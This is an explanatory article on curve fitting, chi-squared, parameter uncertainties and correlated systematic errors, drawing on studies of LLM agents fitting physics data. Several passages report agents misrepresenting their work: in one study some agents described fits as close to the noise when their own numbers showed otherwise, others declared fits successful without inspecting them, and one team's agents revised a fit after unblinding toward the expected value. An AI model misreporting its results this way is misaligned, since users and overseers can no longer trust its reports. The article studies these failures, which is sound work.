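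An optimiser can also stop before it reaches the best fit. In the Paris law run, the agent took its starting values from a straight-line fit to the logarithms of the data, then fitted the growth rates themselves. The second fit weights the points very differently, so it should have changed both parameters. The coefficient C fell by 8%, but the exponent stayed at 3.2583, so the optimiser probably never adjusted it. C was about 10⁻¹¹, hundreds of billions of times smaller than the exponent. The agent used MATLAB, but the documentation for SciPy's curve_fit also warns that parameters of very different sizes can lead to incorrect results.

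Bounds keep parameters within a plausible range, but they can also determine the answer. In a SciPy example with simulated data from y = 2.5e^(−1.3x) + 0.5, an unbounded fit gives a decay constant of 1.37. With the constant capped at 1, the fit returns exactly 1 and adjusts the other two parameters to compensate. An error bar on a parameter at its bound means little, because the usual calculation assumes that chi-squared curves upwards on both sides of the best value.

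Adding bounds also makes curve_fit switch optimisers, which changes how it handles parameters that the data do not determine. If there are any, the default optimiser fills the covariance matrix with infinities, which are hard to miss. The optimiser for bounded fits uses a pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that has none, and this can give an undetermined parameter an uncertainty of zero. A similar fault occurred in the J/ψ fit by Cui and colleagues' agent, where an empty background component made the error bar too small.

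### Where the error bars come from

The covariance matrix from curve_fit depends on how sharply chi-squared rises around its minimum. The absolute_sigma option then determines what the routine does with the uncertainties the user supplied. If the option is True, curve_fit takes them at face value. If it is False, the default, only their relative sizes count, and the routine rescales them all by a common factor that makes the reduced chi-squared exactly 1. The two versions of a parameter's uncertainty are related by

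u(False) = u(True) × √(χ²/ν)

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. With a reduced chi-squared of 2.01, an error of 0.65, the size of the one ChatGPT reported for the hanging masses, becomes 0.92.

The default can also shrink an uncertainty. The student with the resistor had a reduced chi-squared of 0.65, so the default would lower her fit uncertainty from 0.32 to 0.25 ohms. The result would still be 0.25 ohms if she had mistakenly used the scatter of single readings as the σ of each mean, because a factor shared by every σ cancels.

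True is usually right if the measurement uncertainties come from repeated readings or a calibration, because False ignores their known size. False is right when only the relative sizes are known. It estimates the absolute size from the scatter around the curve, which assumes that the model is correct. With three degrees of freedom, that estimate is itself uncertain by about 40%. Robert Kern, who wrote scipy.odr, advised Baden to allow for this by using Student's t-distribution. For a 95% interval with three degrees of freedom, this means multiplying the standard uncertainty by 3.18 instead of 1.96.

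Setting `absolute_sigma=True` can also give the wrong uncertainty if the agent supplies no measurement uncertainties, because `curve_fit` then assumes that each y value is uncertain by 1 in whatever units the file uses. The student's voltages in millivolts would give the correct uncertainty of 0.32 ohms by luck, but the same readings in volts and amperes would give 316 ohms.

The default has surprised scientists for years. In the mailing-list thread *Revisit Unexpected covariance matrix from scipy.optimize.curve_fit*, Aldcroft (2013) complained that the documentation described the inputs as standard deviations while the code used them only as relative weights. Another message in the thread explains how to undo the scaling and recover what physicists and astronomers expect from their own programs, MINUIT and Sherpa. *scipy.optimize.leastsq and covariance matrix meaning* explains that the older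 SciPy routine leastsq does no scaling, so users who don't know their measurement errors have to apply the factor themselves.

The scipy.odr module returns standard errors (sd_beta) that include the scaling and a covariance matrix (cov_beta) that does not. An older SciPy reference page lists both with no note of the difference. An agent that takes the square roots of the matrix's diagonal will therefore report different uncertainties from one that reads the standard errors, even though the fit is the same.

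The value after the ± sign doesn't show which convention produced it, but a reader can convert between them if the report also gives chi-squared and the degrees of freedom. It is unknown how often agents choose the right convention. The materials-science agent reported no parameter uncertainties, and Yuh and colleagues scored predictions and formulas, not error bars.

### Putting an expert's choices in writing

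Many fits need decisions that no general manual covers. In *Teaching an LLM agent to fit XRR curves with X-Ray Calc 3*, Penkov, Peng and Fu (2026) studied X-ray mirrors made of dozens of repeated pairs of thin layers. X-rays reflecting from the layers interfere and produce a curve with a series of peaks. Fitting this curve gives each layer's thickness, roughness and density, as well as the period, which is the thickness of one pair.

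Claude agents working without instructions produced three rounds of fits, and Penkov, the expert in the study, rejected them all. In one, the fourth peak was about seven times too low. Penkov then fitted a curve himself and typed each step and his reason for it into a Claude session, which turned them into a thirteen-step procedure. The researchers identified nine decisions in it and later checked seven of them on simulated curves with a known structure.

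| Decision | Expert's choice | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Where to match the vertical scale | Highest point of the plateau | Replaced: the fit now solves for the scale |
| Smoothing | Always one pass | Replaced: no smoothing |
| Upper end of the range | Past the last visible peak | Replaced: at least the first seven predicted peaks |
| Background level | Read from the curve | Not checked |
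| Parameter bounds | Wide, with density capped at its bulk value | Kept |
| Angular resolution | Tuned to the contrast of the small fringes | Kept |
| Optimiser settings | More candidate structures before more iterations | Kept |
| χ² and the peaks disagree | Trust the peaks | Not checked |
| Fitted density | Left free, with a low value read as mixing between layers | Kept |

The software's manual did not specify eight of the nine, and its section on optimiser settings was a heading with no text. It covered the ninth, the vertical scale, but recommended a different point from the one Penkov used.

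The researchers gave the procedure to new sessions of Claude Sonnet 5, along with one curve and the mirror's nominal design per session. They then compared the results with fits that Penkov had withheld. On cobalt–carbon mirrors, five of six sessions came within 0.3 ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre) of his layer thicknesses, and the sixth came within 0.5 Å. On ruthenium–carbon mirrors, every fit that let the thicknesses drift through the stack came within 1 Å of his values for the repeated layers.

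The agents were worse at judging their fits. Only six of the twelve ruthenium–carbon sessions met the procedure's own criteria, which included a limit of 10 on χ². Two of Penkov's own fits exceeded that limit. This χ² compares logarithms of intensity and does not use the measurement uncertainties, so a limit set on one kind of mirror has no general meaning. The opposite mistake, missing a problem, also occurred. In three fits the layer beneath the mirror came out at 144 Å, while Penkov's values ranged from 13 to 132 Å. The lower bound of 133 Å excluded all of his values, and a rule for widening the bounds did not apply because the fit never reached them.

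The study needed a lot of intervention. The researchers revised the procedure three times before the ruthenium–carbon tests and again before the final ones, and they changed the software interface five times. The software rejected fourteen badly formatted calls from a Claude Opus 5 agent, which then fitted both its curves after receiving a scale factor from earlier work. Penkov stopped judging roughness when he found that the optimiser's random seed could determine which of two layers came out rougher.

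The final procedure ran unchanged in two sessions on each of two tungsten–boron carbide mirrors. The fitted periods were within 0.22 Å of Penkov's, although the real period of about 56 Å was far from the nominal 48 Å. On one mirror, the layer thicknesses also agreed with his to within 0.32 Å. On the other, the fitted metal layer was 1.2 Å thinner than his and the carbide layer 1.4 Å thicker. His model included an extra compound at the boundaries between layers. The procedure added one only if a simpler fit failed, and the simpler fit had passed. All four sessions accepted fits in which the seventh peak was more than a third too low.

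The two sessions on each mirror agreed to within 0.06 Å in every average thickness, so repeating the fit would not have revealed the difference from Penkov's result. His result is also uncertain, because in about 5,000 fits to the simulated curves, the procedure recovered the period but not how much of it is metal and how much is carbide.

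## Judging whether a fit is good

A fitting routine returns a best set of parameters even when no parameters describe the data well. Chi-squared can reveal this, but its value is hard to interpret without knowing what value to expect from a good fit.

Suppose the model is right, the errors are independent and normally distributed, and each σ has the correct size. Each point then adds 1, on average, to the χ² measured from the true curve. Fitting moves the curve closer to the data and lowers χ² by about 1 on average for each fitted parameter, so χ² averages ν, the number of degrees of freedom, with a standard deviation of √(2ν). Dividing by ν gives the reduced chi-squared, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2/ν). *Precision spectroscopy of the 2S-nP transitions in atomic hydrogen* (2025), which fits curves to spectral lines, applies this rule when ν is large and recommends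 the p-value when it is not.

| Degrees of freedom | Middle 95% of reduced χ² values | p-value if reduced χ² is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 to 3.1 | 0.21 |
| 15 | 0.42 to 1.8 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.74 to 1.3 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 to 1.09 | about 10⁻²² |

A reduced chi-squared of 1.5 would be unremarkable for the student's five voltages but would indicate a very poor fit for a spectrum with a thousand points, so readers can't interpret the value unless the agent also reports the degrees of freedom. Calculating the p-value takes one more line of Python, `chi2.sf(chi_squared, dof)`. A high p-value means only that the data are consistent with the model, and they might be consistent with several other models too.

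### How different faults look

Most bad values of chi-squared come from a wrong model or from error bars that are too small or too large. *Field-Tunable Meissner-Levitated Ferromagnetic Microsphere Sensor for Cryogenic Casimir and Short-Range Gravity Tests* (2026) gives the usual interpretation in an appendix. A value far above 1 often indicates an inadequate model, a neglected systematic error or underestimated uncertainties. A value far below 1 often indicates overestimated uncertainties, or correlations that leave fewer independent points than the analyst counted.

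Chi-squared can't distinguish between the causes on either list, because squaring the residuals discards their signs and summing the squares discards their order. A plot of the residuals, each divided by its error bar, shows both.

| Situation | Reduced χ² | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Model and errors right | Near 1 | Mixed signs, about 68% within one error bar |
| Wrong model | Above 1 | Long runs of the same sign, such as a U shape |
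| Errors half their true size | About 4 | Mixed signs, about 38% within one error bar |
| One bad point | Above 1 | One large residual among ordinary ones |
| Errors twice their true size | About 0.25 | Mixed signs, about 95% within one error bar |

Taking more readings at each point also helps to separate the first two causes of a high chi-squared. If the model is wrong, the extra readings shrink the error bars but not the misfit, so chi-squared grows. If the experimenter has underestimated every error by the same factor, chi-squared stays about the same.

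People see patterns in random residuals (*Automated Residual Plot Assessment With the R Package autovi*, 2026). One remedy is to simulate about twenty data sets from the fitted curve with the stated errors, refit each one, and check whether the real residual plot stands out among the simulated ones. Simple numerical checks also help. *Egent* (2025), an agent that measures absorption lines in starlight, calculates the reduced chi-squared and the slope of the residuals, and checks whether neighbouring residuals are correlated.

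Reduced chi-squared values far below 1 get less attention because the fit looks good. With 15 degrees of freedom, chance produces 0.25 or less about once in 600 fits. A more likely explanation is that someone used the scatter of single readings as the uncertainty of a mean, which divides chi-squared by the number of readings averaged. Another is that an error shared by all the points was counted separately at each one. If the student had added her voltmeter's 0.5% scale uncertainty to every voltage, the error bar on the highest would have grown from 1.0 to 2.7 millivolts. A wrong scale does not scatter the points around the line, so chi-squared would have fallen even though the fit was no better. Smoothing the data before the fit also lowers chi-squared, as does inventing data with too little noise.

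Oversized error bars can also hide a wrong model, because they lower chi-squared while the wrong model raises it. A reduced chi-squared near 1 is therefore weaker evidence of a good fit when the uncertainties are guesses. It is no evidence when the analyst calculated the uncertainties from the scatter around the fitted curve, because that makes the value 1 for any model.

### The spring study's four values

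Low and Kalender report a reduced chi-squared for each of their four fits to the spring, two to simulated data and two to a real student's data. The expected values and p-values in the table are calculations based on the published code and do not appear in the paper.

| Fit | Reduced χ² | Expected | p-value on the usual assumptions | Comment reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging masses, simulated | 2.01 | 1.16 | 0.011 | Reasonable |
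| Timing, simulated | 1.61 | About 2 | 0.06 | Reasonably good |
| Hanging masses, real | 1.88 | 1 if the errors are right | Depends on the number of points | None |
| Timing, real | 12.32 | 1 if the errors are right | Below 0.00001 | Not as good as it could be |

The first fit had 16 points and one parameter, leaving 15 degrees of freedom, and its χ² was about 30. If the model and the uncertainties were correct, a χ² at least this large would occur about one time in ninety. ChatGPT called the fit reasonable, but added that the model might not be perfect or that the uncertainties might be slightly underestimated. It could have ruled out a problem with the model, because its own code had generated the data from Hooke's law, the same straight line that it then fitted.

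The uncertainties were too small, partly because the fit left out the force error. With errors of 5% in extension and 2% in force, the true variance around the line is 5² + 2² = 29 in squared per cent. The fit used only 25, so the expected reduced chi-squared is 29/25, or 1.16. Allowing for this raises the p-value only to about 0.04, so most of the excess has another source.

Repeating the published steps with the same random seed gives the same spring constant, 52.12, and the same reduced chi-squared, 2.01. Much of the excess over 1 comes from the point at 0.25 kg, where the simulated extension is 41.5 mm but the fitted line predicts 48.8 mm, a difference of 3.5 error bars. This point contributes 12 of the total χ² of 30, and without it the reduced chi-squared would be 1.20. The code also set each error bar to 5% of the measured extension rather than the true one, so a point that came out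 low by chance got a smaller error bar. In a real experiment, the natural response would be to remeasure the extension at 0.25 kg.

The 1.61 looks like a better fit, but the usual p-value doesn't apply to it. ChatGPT had estimated each period's error bar from five simulated timings, as the prompt asked. An estimate from five numbers is rough, and whenever it comes out too small by chance, the point makes a large contribution to χ². The deviation of a mean from its true value, divided by a standard error estimated from n readings, follows Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The variance of that distribution is

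(n − 1) / (n − 3)

which is 2 for five readings. The expected reduced chi-squared is therefore about 2, slightly less once the line has been fitted, and 1.61 is an ordinary result. An analyst who applied the textbook rule to a value of 2 here would go looking for a fault that didn't exist. If the relative scatter is the same for every mass, pooling the 16 estimates solves the problem, because it brings the expected value down to about 1.03.

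The prompt had also specified a reduced chi-squared between 0.5 and 4, so the 1.61 is poor evidence of ChatGPT's judgement. That range is far too wide, because with 15 degrees of freedom a reduced chi-squared of 4 has a p-value below one in a million.

The paper's main text does not give the number of points in the real data. The fitted line had two parameters, so 1.88 would have a p-value of 0.08 with eight points and 0.02 with sixteen. The other value, 12.32, indicates a bad fit for any plausible number of points. Even with four points, its p-value would be about four in a million.

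The resulting value of 65.97 ± 0.75 N/m differs from the hanging-mass value by about five combined standard uncertainties. Low and Kalender do not discuss the difference, and none of the replies they quote compares the two values.

Underestimated timing errors could explain the reduced chi-squared of 12.32 but not the disagreement between the two methods. The code took its uncertainty from the `sd_beta` output of scipy.odr, which had already multiplied the error bar by √12.32, or 3.5, raising it from 0.21 to 0.75. The larger error bar allows for timing errors 3.5 times as large as the student stated, and the two methods still disagree. If both sheets describe the same spring, something must have shifted one of the slopes, perhaps a miscounted oscillation or a wrong entry in the spreadsheet. A residual plot might have shown whether a few masses were responsible.

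### A faulty test of the fit

Newer agents write their own goodness-of-fit tests, which can be wrong. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026), Claude agents analysed public collider data, including a measurement of Higgs bosons decaying into pairs of tau particles. The first test an agent wrote for that measurement gave a p-value of about 0.99 for every fit. The agent later replaced it with a standard method, the saturated-model test, and the p-value of the main fit dropped to 0.065. A separate statistics program, COMBINE, reproduced that figure.

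The saturated-model test suits data that consist of counts. The fit predicts μᵢ events in each bin of a histogram, and the experiment finds nᵢ. A "saturated" model has a free parameter for every bin, so it predicts exactly nᵢ everywhere and fits as well as any model could. The test compares the likelihoods L of the two, where the likelihood is the probability a model gives to the observed data. For independent counts, the comparison comes to

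q = −2 ln(L_fit / L_saturated) = 2 Σᵢ [μᵢ − nᵢ + nᵢ ln(nᵢ/μᵢ)]

and a larger q means a worse fit. A full collider analysis adds terms for its systematic uncertainties. If the errors were normal with known sizes, q would be the same as χ². With large counts the two nearly agree. A bin with 120 events where the model predicts 100 adds 3.8 to q, while (120 − 100)²/100 is 4. With four events where the model predicts one, q rises by 5.1 and the ordinary formula gives 9.

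When the counts are small, q doesn't follow the chi-squared distribution closely, so the analyst finds its p-value by simulation. The analyst generates many data sets from the fitted model, refits each one, and counts how often q is at least as large as in the real data. This matters for the Higgs analysis because one of its three event categories had only 71 events spread over its histogram.

The original test's p-values should have raised suspicion before anyone read its code. When a model is right, its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only one fit in a hundred has a p-value of 0.99 or higher. A run of such values almost always means that the test is wrong or the uncertainties are much too large. Moreno and colleagues don't say what the coding mistake was, but a very small one can cause this. For the first spring fit, entering the reduced chi-squared instead of chi-squared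 changes the p-value from 0.011 to 0.99997. Fitting a deliberately wrong model would reveal such a mistake, because the test would pass that model too.

The corrected p-value of 0.065 is just above the customary limit of 0.05, so it doesn't rule the model out, but it is much less reassuring than 0.99 was.

### Whether agents act on a bad fit

Calculating chi-squared correctly is of little use if the agent then ignores it. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave agents measurements of simulated devices, such as a motor driving a flywheel, and asked them to fit a physical model to the data. The task stated the noise level, so an agent could check its fit by dividing the typical residual by the noise. They accepted a model if this ratio was at most √2, equivalent to a reduced chi-squared of at most 2.

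Their main analysis covers 138 runs by nine language models, all of which had reached the noise level at least once. Of the 58 failed runs, 39 delivered a fit that missed this limit on the data the agent had fitted. The typical residual in those 39 was 3.6 times the noise, or a reduced chi-squared of about 13. In 23 of the reports, the agent mentioned the excess or a limitation of the model. In ten, it described the fit as close to the noise, although its own numbers showed otherwise.

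The original instructions did not state the acceptance limit. In a follow-up on three combinations of task and model that had often failed, Frochte and Schmidt added it. Agents then compared their fits with the limit in 23 of 24 runs, and 13 runs produced an acceptable model. None of the nine runs with the original instructions did. Part of the problem was therefore the missing limit, which a user can easily supply. The combinations were chosen because they had failed, so the gain would probably be smaller elsewhere.

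Many bad fits came from the way the agents' code interpolated the inputs, not from the physical model or the error bars. The devices received inputs that changed in sudden steps, but the code joined the sampled values with straight lines, which turned each step into a ramp. On one task, this meant that even the true parameters gave residuals 6.2 times the noise in the first experiment. The fit shifted the parameters to compensate, and eight runs on that task, with models from four companies, put the mass about 2.5% too low. On the two tasks where this happened, agents had looked for patterns in the residuals in 19 of 22 bad fits but only 16 of 38 good ones, so finding a pattern evidently didn't lead them to the interpolation.

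Cui and colleagues found that when their agent ran many fits in a batch, it tended to rely on the fitting program's status message and the quality of the covariance matrix, and could declare a fit successful without inspecting the distributions. A status message of "converged" means that the search found a minimum, which can happen even when the model describes the data poorly.

### Comparing one model with another

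Agents often fit several models and keep the one with the lowest chi-squared. This favours complicated models, because adding a parameter can lower the minimum chi-squared but can't raise it. Two common criteria correct for this by adding a penalty for each of the k parameters, and the preferred model is the one with the lowest total. For normal errors of known size, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is χ² + 2k and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is χ² + k ln N, where N is the number of data points.

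*CosmoAgent* (2026), a system that proposes cosmological theories and fits them to observations, shows that the choice of criterion can change which model is preferred. The standard model of cosmology had a χ² of 1645.3, and all eight agent runs found a model with a lower value. In the run with the best AIC, a five-parameter model had a χ² of 1638.0 and an AIC 3.3 below the standard model's, which implies that it used two extra parameters to lower χ² by 7.3. BIC was lower for the standard model in all eight comparisons. With about 1,600 data points, as a χ² of this size suggests, BIC's penalty for two extra parameters is nearly 15, more than the improvement in χ². Neither criterion accounts for the number of theories an agent tried, so even the AIC result overstates the case for the new models.

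Comparing models can also reveal differences that the reduced chi-squared hides. For one of Frochte and Schmidt's devices, a battery-driven motor, two friction laws both fitted to within 1.03 times the noise in every experiment. Their χ² values differed by about 300 over some 14,000 residuals, which changes the reduced chi-squared by only 0.02. But if two models have the same number of parameters and the noise is as stated, that difference makes the data about e¹⁵⁰ times more probable under the model with the lower χ² than under the other. An agent that rounded both reduced chi-squared values to 1.0 would have missed this decisive difference.

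Comparing two fits is fair only if both use the same data, treated the same way. Penkov and colleagues compared an agent's fit to a cobalt–carbon mirror with Penkov's own. The agent's fit scored better on the curve as the agent had scaled and trimmed it, with 7.28 against 11.05 for Penkov's structure. But it was 7% worse on the curve as Penkov had prepared it.

### Good fits with the wrong parameters

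Even a fit that passes every test of its residuals can give parameters that make no physical sense. One of the motor models in Frochte and Schmidt's study matched all the measurements to within 1.03 times the noise, yet it delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy from 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy. The agent had separately fitted two constants that physics requires to be equal, and the data were not enough to show that the fitted values were wrong. Comparing the input and output power exposed the mistake immediately.

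In *Stargazer*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents get a good fit but a wrong answer. Eight agents had to work out how many planets orbit a star, and on what orbits, from changes in the star's velocity. Across all models and levels of difficulty, the agents met the statistical criteria more than 70% of the time. The physical criteria required the right number of planets and closely matching orbits, and on the hardest tasks every model met them less than 40% of the time. No agent solved any of the 20 tasks based on real observations, although the researchers recovered the published answers with standard software.

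Lenient statistical criteria explain part of the gap. A fitted model needed a better BIC than a flat line, and its typical residual could be up to 1.5 times the usual measurement error, roughly a reduced chi-squared of 2.25. A conventional program also solved only 5% of the hard simulated tasks, so the difficulty was not specific to language models. The agents included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed.

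*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested current language models as agents that heated a simulated sample, fitted a model of heat flow, and reported properties such as the sample's conductivity with 95% intervals. In 38 of the 93 tasks, the supplied heat-flow model left out some of the physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the sample. On one practice task of this kind, the fitted curve looked nearly perfect but the conductivity was 12% too low. The residuals had a clear pattern and reached 25 times the noise, but this is easy to miss in a plot that shows only the data and the curve.

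| Model, at default settings | 95% intervals containing the true value | Runs in which it named the missing physics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% |

The other six language models did worse than Opus 5.5, with 20% to 56% of their intervals containing the true value. Opus typically based its final answer on data that its fitted model missed by 21 times the noise, which gives a reduced chi-squared in the hundreds. GPT-6 Astra instead designed experiments in which the missing physics had little effect, such as using gentle heating when conductivity changes with temperature. Its final fits typically missed the data by 1.4 times the noise.

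An accurate prediction did not show that a model had the right material properties. On these tasks, the current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra always predicted a further, hidden measurement to within their stated range, even when the material properties they gave were wrong.

Weston and colleagues told the three Claude 5.5 models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, that their intervals assumed the fitted model was correct and needed widening, but this made no difference. Describing GPT-6 Astra's strategy to them brought their estimates closer to the truth, but their intervals also narrowed and still missed the true value about as often. More reasoning helped considerably. At Opus's second-highest setting, its intervals contained the true value 97% of the time, though it wrote about 13 times as much text per task. At its default setting, Opus gives users less reliable intervals, but the written result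 looks much the same.

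## Handling systematic and correlated uncertainties

Chi-squared can't detect an error that leaves the points in agreement with the curve, such as a wrong scale on a voltmeter. To find such errors, an analyst has to think about how the measurement works, estimate how large each error could be, and keep track of which data points share it.

### Finding, varying and combining the sources

To find systematic uncertainties, analysts usually start with published analyses of similar data and the formula for the result, since every factor in the formula has an uncertainty. They then change one assumption at a time by a plausible amount, rerun the whole analysis, and record how far the result moves and in which direction.

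Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI*, followed this procedure with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They measured thrust, which describes how closely the particles from a collision fly along a single line, in electron–positron collisions that CERN's ALEPH detector recorded in 1994. The agents wrote and ran all the code, while physicists directed them and reviewed each stage. These are the main variations:

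| Source of uncertainty | Variation | Shift used |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of particle tracks | Minimum number of detector hits raised from 4 to 7 | The shift itself |
| Slow charged particles | Minimum momentum raised from 0.2 to 0.4 GeV | The shift itself |
| Energy scale for neutral particles | Raised and lowered | Larger of two |
| Undetected neutral particles | 2.5% deleted at random | The shift itself |
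| Correction for detector blurring | 4 or 6 iterations instead of 5 | Larger of two |
| Simulation behind that correction | Adjusted to match three other programs | Largest of three |

When several variations are alternatives for the same ingredient, the table uses only the largest shift. Badea and colleagues then combined the different sources in quadrature. Suppose three simulation programs each move a bin by 3% in the same direction. Adding those shifts in quadrature would give 5.2%, and adding a fourth, nearly identical program would raise the total to 6%, even though the actual uncertainty had not grown.

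A variation also has to leave the definition of the measured quantity unchanged. Earlier ALEPH analysts had estimated one uncertainty by removing neutral particles. Badea and colleagues rejected this method because thrust calculated from charged particles alone is a different quantity, so the shift would have been unphysically large.

### A shared error in ten bins

Suppose an experiment measures a distribution in ten bins. Each bin has an independent uncertainty of 2%, and the calibration could shift all ten together, with a standard uncertainty of 5%. In squared per cent, each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix C is 2² + 5² = 29, and every other entry is 5² = 25. If r is the vector of percentage differences between the data and the prediction, χ² = rᵀC⁻¹r.

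| Treatment of the 5% common error | χ² if all bins are 5% high | χ² if bins alternate 5% high and 5% low |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Added to each bin as if independent | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Full covariance matrix | 0.98 | 62.5 |

Leaving out the common error makes an ordinary calibration shift look like a failure of the theory, because with ten degrees of freedom, chance produces a χ² of 62.5 or more only about once in a billion experiments. Treating the common error as independent from bin to bin hides a real failure. The alternating pattern then has an unremarkable χ² of 8.6, even though a shared calibration can't push neighbouring bins in opposite directions.

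The full matrix separates the two cases. It gives the same χ² as a fit with an extra parameter b, the calibration shift in units of its standard uncertainty:

χ² = min over b of [ Σᵢ (rᵢ − 5b)² / 2² + b² ]

If all the bins are 5% high, setting b close to 1 removes nearly all the disagreement and adds a penalty of about 1 to chi-squared. If the bins alternate, no value of b improves the fit, so chi-squared stays at 62.5. The 0.98 would be suspiciously low for real data, but it is that low because the example has no random scatter, which would add about 9.

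The choice also affects any average over the bins. The correct uncertainty on the mean of the ten bins is 5.0%, but treating the common error as independent gives 1.7%. An agent can easily make this mistake if it reads a published table that gives only a total uncertainty for each bin, since the table doesn't show how much of each total the bins share.

### Problems with the full matrix

Using the full covariance matrix can bias a fit. According to *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, a common scale error can shift the best-fit values as well as widen their uncertainties, while a common offset, such as a zero error, only widens the uncertainties.

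The bias, which physicists call Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle, appears when the analyst calculates the scale error as a percentage of each measured value. A reading that is low by chance then gets a smaller error, so the fit gives it more weight. *Fitting Parton Distribution Data with Multiplicative Normalization Uncertainties* (2009) shows that if n consistent readings share a fractional scale error s, their fitted average is too low by a factor of about 1/(1 + ns²) when n is large. With a 5% scale error, a hundred readings give an average 20% too low, but the quoted uncertainty is only about 4.5%.

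One remedy is to calculate the scale error from a fixed prediction instead of the data. Another is to separate the uncertainty in a distribution's overall size from the uncertainty in its shape, as *Parametrized uncertainties in the spectral function model of neutrino charged-current quasielastic interactions* (2023) does.

A covariance matrix may also be rank-deficient, meaning it has no inverse. This happens when the analyst builds it from fewer independent sources of error than there are bins. Without the 2% errors, for instance, every entry in the ten-bin matrix is 25. An agent might get around this with a pseudoinverse, which SciPy uses in bounded fits. But χ² is then 1 when all the bins are 5% high and exactly 0 when they alternate between high and low, even though a shared calibration error can't explain the alternating pattern.

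### The MIT study

Both problems occurred in the MIT study by Moreno and colleagues (revised June 2026), in which agents also wrote the faulty goodness-of-fit test. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 carried out six analyses, five of ALEPH data and one of data from CMS, a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They planned each analysis, selected the collisions, estimated backgrounds and uncertainties, fitted the data, reviewed one another's work and wrote a full report. Each analysis took about ten hours.

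A human had to approve unblinding, the step in which the agents look at all the real data in the region that determines the result. Until then, the agents worked without human input beyond the prompt, but humans also reviewed the work afterwards.

The prompts gave different amounts of help. The Higgs prompt specified which background to estimate from data and a 10–15% uncertainty to assume in the number of Z bosons. For the ALEPH analyses, the agents could search the experiment's published papers, which probably contain most of the accepted values. Agreement with those values is therefore weaker evidence than in a blind test.

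| Quantity | Agents' value | Published value | Pull | Agents' uncertainty relative to published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z boson mass (GeV) | 91.164 ± 0.040 | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | −0.6 | 13 times |
| Z boson width (GeV) | 2.451 ± 0.012 | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | −3.4 | 3 times |
| Peak cross-section for Z decays to hadrons (nb) | 42.47 ± 0.69 | 41.559 ± 0.058 | +1.3 | 12 times |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.86 ± 0.17 | 2.984 ± 0.008 | −0.7 | 21 times |
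| Share of hadronic Z decays that produce b quarks | 0.214 ± 0.023 | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | −0.1 | 16 times |
| Forward–backward asymmetry of b quarks | 0.070 ± 0.025 | 0.093 ± 0.005 | −0.9 | 5 times |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | +0.8 | 5 times |
| Strong coupling | 0.106 ± 0.020 | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | −0.6 | 22 times |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 1.01 ± 0.41 | +0.2 | 3 times |

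Eight of the nine pulls are below 2 in size, mostly because the agents' uncertainties are large. Seven of the agents' values differ from the published ones by more than four times the published uncertainty. For the Z mass, the agents' statistical uncertainty of 0.003 GeV alone would have given a pull of −5.7. Including their systematic uncertainty of 0.040 GeV changed it to −0.6.

This can hide an error, as it does with the agents' value for the strong coupling, which sets the strength of the force between quarks. The value is 9.8% too low, but its uncertainty is 17% of the accepted value, so the pull is only −0.6. With an uncertainty of 3%, the pull would have been −3.2. Moreno and colleagues warn against reading the small pull as genuine agreement. A reader who saw only the pull would have no reason to look for the cause of the offset.

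The Z width is the only value that clearly disagrees with the published result, yet its uncertainty was one of the smallest relative to the published uncertainty. Physicists determine the width by measuring how quickly the collision rate falls on either side of the Z peak. An error that changes every rate by the same percentage doesn't change the peak's shape, as in the ten-bin example. But the agents' error varied with energy. They hadn't fully corrected for the share of collisions that their selection retained at energies away from the peak, and this made the peak look too narrow.

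#### A background assumption in the Higgs result

The Higgs signal strength is the measured rate of a process divided by the predicted rate, so the expected value is 1. The agents' first fit to the unblinded data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. They had assigned an arbitrary 35% uncertainty to the simulated background from top-quark pairs. They had measured this background in a separate sample rich in top quarks but hadn't used the measurement in the fit. When they did, the background came out at 0.65 ± 0.08 times the simulated amount and the signal strength rose to 1.20 ± 1.13.

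The change is about three-quarters of the error bar, so neither result would have looked wrong by itself. The second is better supported because it replaces a guess with a measurement. However, the agents made the change after unblinding, and it moved the result closer to the expected value. Physicists blind their analyses to avoid scrutinizing unwelcome results more than welcome ones. The separate program that reproduced the final fit doesn't guard against this bias, since it used the same inputs and would presumably have reproduced 0.34 too.

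Moreno and colleagues estimate that the agents would still have an uncertainty of about 0.65 if their data, simulations and systematic precision matched those of the CMS collaboration. The published uncertainty is ± 0.41, so some of the gap comes from the design of the agents' analysis. The agents wrote that their uncertainty was large because they used a single decay channel and only part of the data, but the published result comes from the same channel.

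#### An exclusion claim that depended on correlations

Another analysis measured the Lund jet plane, a map of how a quark's energy splits among the particles it produces. In their first draft, the agents claimed that the data excluded the standard simulation programs "at high significance". A reviewing agent traced this claim to an oversimplified treatment of correlated systematic uncertainties, and the final version does not include it.

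The measured density is 9–18% above the predictions of the modern simulation programs, and multiplying those predictions by 1.10 to 1.17 removes the overall excess. But when the agents fitted this factor with the full covariance matrix, they got 0.32 to 0.68, which would move the predictions further from the data. They correctly identified this result as Peelle's puzzle. A nearly uniform shift accounted for two-thirds of the variance in their systematic errors.

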